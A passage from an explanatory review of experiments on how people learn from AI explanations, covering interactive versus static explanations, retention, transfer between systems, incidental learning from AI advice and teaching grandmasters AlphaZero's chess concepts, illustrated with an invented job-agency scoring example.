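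Everyone predicted the AI's decision for ten people before the lesson and for the same ten people afterwards. The groups did about equally well before it. Afterwards, the group that had chosen its questions did better (*p* = 0.004). The researchers don't give an effect size, but their test statistic, *U* = 998, is enough to work one out. *U* counts the pairs, with one person from each group, in which the person who read the report scored higher. With 54 readers and 53 people who asked questions, the share of pairs in which the questioner scored higher is

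$$\frac{54 \times 53 - 998}{54 \times 53} = 0.65$$

If the dialogue had made no difference, the share would be 0.5. So this is a moderate effect, and about a third of the time, a person who asked questions would still do worse than one who read the report. The two groups didn't differ in how well they thought they understood the AI.

Mindlin and colleagues also found that the people who learned the most tended to ask first which attributes mattered, and then what would happen if one of them changed. Across the group, asking about particular attributes had a correlation of 0.51 with understanding. People who ask more questions may simply be more interested or more careful, so these results don't establish that counsellors should ask what-if questions. Oddly, the best and the worst learners agreed that the what-if answers were the least useful.

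A bigger concern is that excluding participants may have biased the comparison. The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed 107. To catch inattentive participants, they had added a meaningless attribute called "work life balance", which the explanations always presented as the least important one. They removed people who cited it as a reason in the final test, but some of those people may have paid attention and misunderstood. Removing them would make whichever format confused more people, the long report or the chat, look better than it was. If that was the chat, the exclusions may explain part of its advantage. The researchers don't say how many people they removed from each group for this reason.

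Other studies of interactive explanations, including those by Cheng and colleagues and by Bove and colleagues, have mixed results. In 2026, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology suggested a reason in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*. They argue that people with interactive explanations could often find out more about the model than people with static ones. If they then do better on a test, the extra information may be the cause, and the same information on a printed page might have worked as well.

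To separate the two, they let 64 students explore an AI with the same ten cases and as many explanations as they liked. Each click produced ten counterfactuals, which are versions of the case with small changes that reverse the AI's decision. The features had no meaning beyond the labels A to E, so students couldn't rely on common sense. One group could only click for explanations. Another had sliders to control which features the counterfactuals should change. For a third, the computer set the sliders at random.

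| | Only clicking | Random sliders | Own sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score (of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-reported understanding (1–7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with their own sliders explored about twice as much as those who could only click, and so probably saw more explanations, but they did no better when their understanding was tested. They also found the task more demanding and frustrating, and felt that they understood less.

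Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the group without sliders may have had an illusion of explanatory depth, because it had the least control and gave itself the highest ratings. But this group's test scores were at least as high as everyone else's, which doesn't quite fit that explanation. Perhaps the sliders showed the other students how much there was to find out about the AI, as Schmude and colleagues' overview of 36 questions did for their participants.

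The study is too small to rule out a benefit. Given the spread of scores, having one's own sliders could plausibly raise the average by as much as 0.6 points or lower it by 1.2. The average score was also fairly high in every group, which left limited room for improvement.

Mindlin and colleagues had already dealt with the problem of unequal information before Kölmel and colleagues, who believe that they are the first to compare kinds of interactivity while giving everyone the same information. In the Mindlin study, one group's report contained every answer that the other group could ask for, so the people who asked questions saw, if anything, less. The two studies may differ because they gave people different things to control. Someone who clicks on "What happens if this changes?" can think about the AI alone, but setting five sliders also requires thinking about the sliders. For Eva, a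 short list of good questions would probably be more useful than a control panel.

### Words, pictures and memory

Explanations can also present the same content in different forms. In *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025) showed 293 people mock-ups of a weather app and a sleep tracker. Some read a couple of sentences about how the app worked, for example that the real temperature could differ from the weather app's forecast by a certain number of degrees. Others saw this range as a shaded band around the temperature curve, and some got no explanation.

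People found the text more satisfying than the graphics, felt that they understood the app better with it, and were more likely to pick the correct description of how the app worked. This is one of the few experiments in which self-reported and tested understanding favoured the same explanation. The researchers had expected people to prefer the graphics.

The test may have favoured text, though. It had one question per app, and the four possible answers were written descriptions. People who had read a sentence about the forecast could look for an answer that resembled it, while people who had seen a shaded band had to put it into words first. The result might have been different if people had drawn the likely range of temperatures instead. Most participants were also students, who are used to learning from text.

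People who learned from decision trees struggled to recall them, so good memory might matter for explanations in general, but there is little direct evidence on this. In *Working memory and the need for explainable AI* (2025), Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues tested how well 215 adults remembered the positions of numbers on a grid. They then asked the participants how important it would be to understand an AI that detects skin cancer, sets the price of car insurance or selects social media posts.

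Liebherr and colleagues found that people with better working memory did not want explanations more than others did. Participants tended to want them more for health and insurance than for social media. But the researchers measured only the wish to understand and gave nobody an explanation, so we can't conclude from their result whether people with poor working memory learn less from explanations or just as much.

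### Why the results differ so much

Earlier experiments also had mixed results. According to *Rules or Weights?*, one study found that rules helped people predict an AI's decisions with less effort, a broader one found that weights worked better, and a large comparison found decision trees easier to follow than logistic regression. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite a series of large experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which explanations sometimes made people worse at noticing a model's mistakes. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested people before and after they saw several kinds of explanation. According to Mindlin and colleagues, the tests showed no clear trend that explanations help, and people who got a combination of explanations did not understand significantly more.

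The findings disagree partly because the studies made different comparisons. *Rules or Weights?* and the studies by Kruschel, Kölmel and Mindlin and their colleagues gave every group an explanation, so they can show only which kind of explanation works better. The study by He and colleagues included a group without explanations, but its feature test compared only people who had them.

Results also depend heavily on whether people can see the explanation during the test. In the forest cases, this alone moved the result from 57% to 95%.

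The best explanation method also depends on the model being explained. A list of weights suited the wine data, where the relationships were closer to straight lines, while a tree suited the mushroom data. Any general ranking of explanation methods should therefore be treated with suspicion, since a researcher who had tested only one of these datasets would probably have recommended the method that suited it.

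Most of these models are also tiny by current standards, with between five and 11 inputs, so a participant can hope to learn what each input does. That isn't possible with a language model, whose input can be any text. The experiment with ranked Twitter/X posts included a language model but gave people no explanations. A language model can also write an explanation of its own answer. This explanation may be easy to read, but unlike a list of the AMS weights, it doesn't have to match what produced the answer.

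The closest evidence comes from Siddhant Arora and colleagues, who asked people to edit texts to change a classifier's decision. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that explanations of single decisions didn't help and even made people's decisions worse. But Mindlin and colleagues report that general information about which words mattered to the model did help people make useful edits. If this holds for larger models, people may learn more from a description of how a language model tends to behave than from its reasons for one answer. This is a guess, because a text classifier has only a few possible outputs.

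Finally, many of these results describe only people who could read the explanation. *Rules or Weights?* excluded 300 people who failed a short comprehension check, nearly as many as the 340 who took part. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 165 out of 500 in the same way. This makes sense for studying how people reason with an explanation once they can read it, but an employment agency can't exclude a third or half of its job-seekers. The averages would probably be lower if everyone were included.

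## Does the understanding last and carry over to new cases?

A test at the end of the training day can't show how well a counsellor will cope when she later needs what she learned. She may finish her training in March and not need it until October. By then she may have forgotten some of the weights, and her client may be unlike anyone in the training material.

Psychologists who study teaching separate performance from learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of decades of experiments, defines performance as what we can observe during a lesson or immediately after it, and learning as a relatively permanent change that supports retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe retention as keeping knowledge and skills over weeks, months and years.

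### Good scores that fade

People and animals can learn a lot while their performance stays the same. In 1930, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found food only from day 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the rats that never got food. Once they started finding food, their errors quickly fell to about the level of the rats that had always found it, so they must have been learning the maze all along.

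People can also perform well and learn little, which is more worrying for XAI. Soderstrom and Bjork report that practising the same thing over and over usually improves short-term performance, while spreading practice out usually improves long-term learning. In a study for the British postal service, for example, workers learned to type postcodes more effectively when they spread their practice over more days. People often learn the most under the training conditions that cause the most errors.

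So the better of two explanations on the day may be the worse one later. These invented averages show how that could happen at AMS:

| Training | Same day | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights several times | 85% | 55% |
| Predicting scores and checking them | 70% | 65% |

A researcher who tested the counsellors only on the day of the training would recommend the wrong training. The counsellors might agree, because learners tend to mistake their performance during a lesson for learning and may prefer the less effective method.

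Continuing to study after reaching a perfect score can help people remember what they learned. In 1929, Krueger had one group study lists of words until they could recall every word, and had another group study the lists twice as many times as it took to reach that point. The second group remembered more when tested up to 28 days later. An XAI tutorial that ends as soon as someone passes a comprehension check stops at the same point as the first group, so people may forget more of it than if they had kept studying.

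### A change and a state

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) also separates learning from understanding. Learning can change a person's knowledge, skills or dispositions. Understanding is a sufficiently accurate and connected grasp of a subject, a state that a person can maintain without learning anything more.

This affects how researchers should read a before-and-after test. Suppose Petra gets 90% of her cases right in January, takes a refresher course in June and gets 90% right in July. Her gain is zero, but the course may be the reason she still understands the formula. To find out, AMS would have to compare her with counsellors who didn't take the course.

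Understanding can also go out of date even when a person remembers everything they learned. If AMS cut the bonus for a short earlier registration from 0.65 to 0.25, Eva's score would fall from 61% to 51%, but Petra would still say 61% unless someone told her about the change. She would need to learn the new formula, and practising the old one would only reinforce her mistake.

Zhu and colleagues also distinguish understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI produces its outputs, much as Petra could understand the formula without understanding the job market. Many experiments on learning from AI measure only what people learn about the phenomenon.

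### From one system to a similar one

AMS counsellors have to work with two formulas, one for the short-term score and one for the long-term score. A counsellor who has learned the short-term weights might assume the long-term weights are the same, which leads to mistakes, or she might learn a second list from scratch, which takes a lot of effort.

Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, propose explaining the second system by how it differs from the first. Their method applies to explanations that give each input a weight. If $\mathbf{w}_1$ is the list of weights for the first system and $\mathbf{w}_2$ is the list for the second, then

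$$\mathbf{w}_2 = A\,\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{b}$$

The form of $A$ and $\mathbf{b}$ depends on how the systems differ:

- If the same prediction works differently for different groups, such as small and large houses, the explanation adds an amount to some of the weights.
- If the systems predict different things from the same inputs, it multiplies each weight by a number. In one example, age counts 1.6 times as much for heart disease as for diabetes, while body mass index (BMI) counts about the same. Average blood sugar counts 5.1 times less, and in the opposite direction.
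- If the systems use different inputs, a table converts one set into the other. For someone who weighs 70 kg and is 170 cm tall, BMI rises by about 0.35 for each extra kilogram and falls by about 0.28 for each extra centimetre. If each BMI point adds 2 points of risk, a kilogram adds about 0.7 and a centimetre subtracts about 0.6.

The method favours explanations that leave most weights unchanged, so that people have less to remember.

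Wang and colleagues tested the second kind of explanation on 400 online participants, who worked with two systems, covering either two diseases or two kinds of air pollution. For the second system, one group got no explanation, one got the first system's weights, one got the second system's own weights, and one got the first system's weights with the multipliers. In each of 20 cases, participants made an estimate with the weights hidden, revised it using any explanation they had, and then saw the answer. Finally, they tried to recall the weights and how the two systems were related.

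Participants who got the multipliers were best at saying how much more or less each input counted in the second system. Wang and colleagues report that these participants also recalled the weights better than the other groups. The type of explanation made a significant overall difference to predictions for air pollution (*p* = 0.0016), but for health its effect depended on which of the two systems a case came from.

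In another experiment, 222 people learned about two systems with different inputs. The conversion table helped them recall the second system's weights, but it was hard to use. In earlier interviews, a nursing student and a public administration student didn't understand it at all. Wang and colleagues report that the table also helped people see how the inputs were related, although the overall test for health was not significant by their cutoff (*p* = 0.0148, cutoff 0.0114).

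These experiments show that a comparison can be a good way to teach people about a second system. They provide less evidence about whether people can carry over what they learned on their own, which is what transfer usually means. Participants saw cases from both systems in mixed order from the start, so nobody mastered one before meeting the other. The group that got no explanation of the second system came closest to a test of transfer. In the interviews, students in that position tended to reuse the first system's weights, including the ones that didn't apply.

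The main accuracy measure also compared participants' estimates with the output of the simplified explanation, not with the AI's prediction. A participant could therefore get a perfect score and still be wrong about the AI wherever the explanation was wrong.

### Learning from an AI's advice

Most people use an AI system without being taught about it. They ask for advice, act on it and may learn something in the process, which psychologists call incidental learning. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn this way when the advice comes with explanations.

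Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each fact about nutrition, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, came up in three different questions. The first measured what participants already knew. They got some form of help with the second, and the third showed whether they had learned the fact. The researchers measured improvement as a share of the possible improvement:

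$$c = \frac{\text{later score} - \text{first score}}{1 - \text{first score}}$$

Someone who rises from 50% to 65% gets 0.30. If a score falls, the formula divides by the first score instead.

Three experiments tested three kinds of help from a simulated AI that was always right. The last column shows how well the same participants learned facts for which they were told only whether their answer was correct.

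| The AI's help | Improvement with help | Learning | Learning without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after participants had answered alone | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them significantly more than no AI help. Gajos and Mamykina suggest this is because people can accept a recommendation without thinking about the explanation, but have to work out the answer when they see only the explanation.

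Comparisons between rows are weaker than comparisons within a row, because each experiment had different participants. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, and most in the third were paid workers. But the researchers repeated the third experiment with volunteers only and got the same pattern, so payment probably doesn't explain the result.

People who enjoy thinking hard learned more from the explanation alone (0.39) than people who enjoy it less (0.26). At AMS, a counsellor might learn more from a screen that gave the reasons and let her choose the group than from one that displayed "medium". However, such a screen could widen the gap in how much counsellors learn, and a real system would sometimes give her bad reasons.

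Later studies of AI assistance have had mixed results. Zhu and colleagues cite one in which people who had used AI without restrictions did worse once they had to work alone, and another in which a structured AI tutor helped students learn. A third, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, adapted an AI's help to improve both decisions and learning, but learning improved less consistently than decisions did.

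### Feedback after the decision

An AI can also give its answer after people have made their own decision. Förster, Broder and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more, tell me more*, asked 573 people whether street photographs came from Berlin, Hamburg, Tel Aviv or Jerusalem. After each of ten answers, participants saw the answer of an AI that was right 88% of the time. For about half of them, LIME also highlighted the parts of the photograph that had influenced the AI, such as Hamburg's red bricks. Participants never learned where the photographs were really from.

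The study concludes that explanations improve learning for people with less prior knowledge, defined as never having visited Germany or Israel. But its measure of "learning outcome" is participants' own rating of how much they had learned. That rating had a correlation of only 0.06 with the number of correct answers, so people who felt they had learned a lot did hardly any better than people who didn't.

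The evidence that explanations improved people's answers is weak. Across all participants, the direct effect was not significant. The published correlation implies that people with explanations averaged about 0.25 more correct answers out of ten. When the researchers split the sample by prior knowledge, they found effects on performance in both groups, but only by accepting *p* values up to 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05.

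Participants also learned from the same ten rounds that were used to score them, so the score includes their first answer, which they gave before receiving any feedback. A separate set of photographs at the end, without the AI, would have been a better measure of what they had learned. Förster and colleagues suggest that future studies measure performance before and after the task and follow people for longer.

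### Teaching chess grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people what it knows. They looked for ideas in AlphaZero that strong players didn't already have and could learn.

They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were likely to be difficult. AlphaZero plans by comparing possible continuations of a game. The researchers assumed that it prefers one continuation because of some concept, which they represented as a list of numbers, $v$. If $z_t^+$ is the network's internal activity at step $t$ of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^-$ is its activity at the same step of a rejected one, they looked for

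$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \text{ for every } t$$

At every step, the concept must be at least as present in the preferred continuation as in the rejected one. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, keeps the concept simple by making most entries zero.

This produced many candidates, but fewer than 2% of them passed two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether this "student" chose the same moves as AlphaZero in new positions, and compared it with a student trained on random positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better than patterns from human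 games, and it removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
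| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before, and the new puzzles may have been easier. Learning also varied by concept. On a concept that combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's, one player solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. On another concept, a player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but failed to find its move in a new puzzle afterwards.

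The AI students had a comparison group, but the grandmasters did not. After seeing a dozen solutions, a grandmaster might have learned only that the natural-looking move is usually wrong in these puzzles, which would raise their score whatever concept a puzzle illustrated. Different players studied different concepts, so the researchers could have checked for this by also giving each player new puzzles on a concept that only someone else had studied.

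The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), concludes that machine-guided teaching is possible at the highest human level. The results support this, but four players are too few to estimate how often such teaching would work.

It is harder to say whether the grandmasters came to understand AlphaZero or chess. Choosing AlphaZero's move is a form of forward simulation, which tests understanding of the system. But AlphaZero usually plays the best move, so a grandmaster can match it just by playing better chess. The grandmasters' comments were also about chess. One explained that a bishop move was clever because it provoked a pawn advance that weakened Black's position.

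Positions where AlphaZero's habits differ from good practical play could distinguish understanding AlphaZero from understanding chess. According to Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero has no preference for faster wins, while people with a better position often simplify to win sooner and with less risk. Suppose a quick move and a slow move both win, and AlphaZero tends to play the slow one. A person would need to understand AlphaZero, not just chess, to predict that choice reliably. Without such a test, the grandmasters' gains are better evidence that they learned about chess. The gains are no evidence that they know how the network arrives at its moves.

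### What theories of learning suggest

In their position paper, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty suggest using theories of learning to plan, design and evaluate explanations. They list eight kinds. The AMS examples here are invented.

| Theory | How people learn | What AMS might do |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Rewards and corrections change what they do | Tell a counsellor at once when she misjudges a score |
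| Cognitive | They take in, organise, store and retrieve information | Group the nine characteristics so that they are easier to recall |
| Constructivist | They build knowledge from their own experience | Let her change a client's record and work out the rule |
| Experiential | They practise where they will use the skill | Train her at her own desk with past cases |
| Humanistic | They direct their own learning | Let her choose which questions to pursue |
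| Reflective | They connect new ideas to old ones by thinking them over | Ask what surprised her about a score |
| Social | They take part in a community | Have counsellors discuss difficult cases |
| Motivational | They expect to succeed and value the result | Show her how the training helps her clients |

The theories can lead to different designs. If people learn mainly by taking in information, an explanation should be as clear and complete as possible, but if they have to build knowledge themselves, it should leave them something to work out. Gajos and Mamykina's third experiment fits the constructivist view better, because people learned from an explanation that left them to draw the conclusion.

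People often ignore AI explanations, so they first need the motivation to engage with them. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty recommend saving the effort for cases where learning is useful. They also warn that explanations can hinder learning when they draw attention to a misleading pattern, like the one that led Karl to expect the same score for Ines as for Eva.

The suggestion that people may not always need an explanation of the algorithm makes sense when the goal is to learn about the subject. People learned about avocados from the nutrition explanations, which didn't cover how the AI worked. The suggestion makes less sense when someone has to judge the system itself, as counsellors do when they decide whether to overrule a score.

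### Testing people again later

None of these four studies measured retention over weeks or months. Gajos and Mamykina's participants typically finished the study in six minutes, and Wang and colleagues tested recall at the end of a session of about 70 minutes. Förster and colleagues measured performance during the lesson, and Schut and colleagues did not test participants again after the new puzzles. We therefore don't know whether anything people learned from these explanations lasted, though four studies are too few to show how rare delayed tests are in XAI.

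A delayed test would not be hard to design for AMS. A trainer could randomly assign half the counsellors to take the test on the training day and the other half to take it six weeks later. Testing everyone twice would give them extra practice, which might improve the later result. Counsellors also learn from their daily work, so each half would need a comparison group that hadn't received the explanation. The trainer would have to follow up with people who missed the later test, because those who turn up may be the ones who remember the most.

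A delayed test is more useful if it includes both clients from the training and new ones. If counsellors still do well on the familiar clients after six weeks but misjudge a new one such as Ines, they have remembered the examples but can't apply what they learned to new cases. Repeating the same cases would do little to help them, so the trainer should give them more varied ones.
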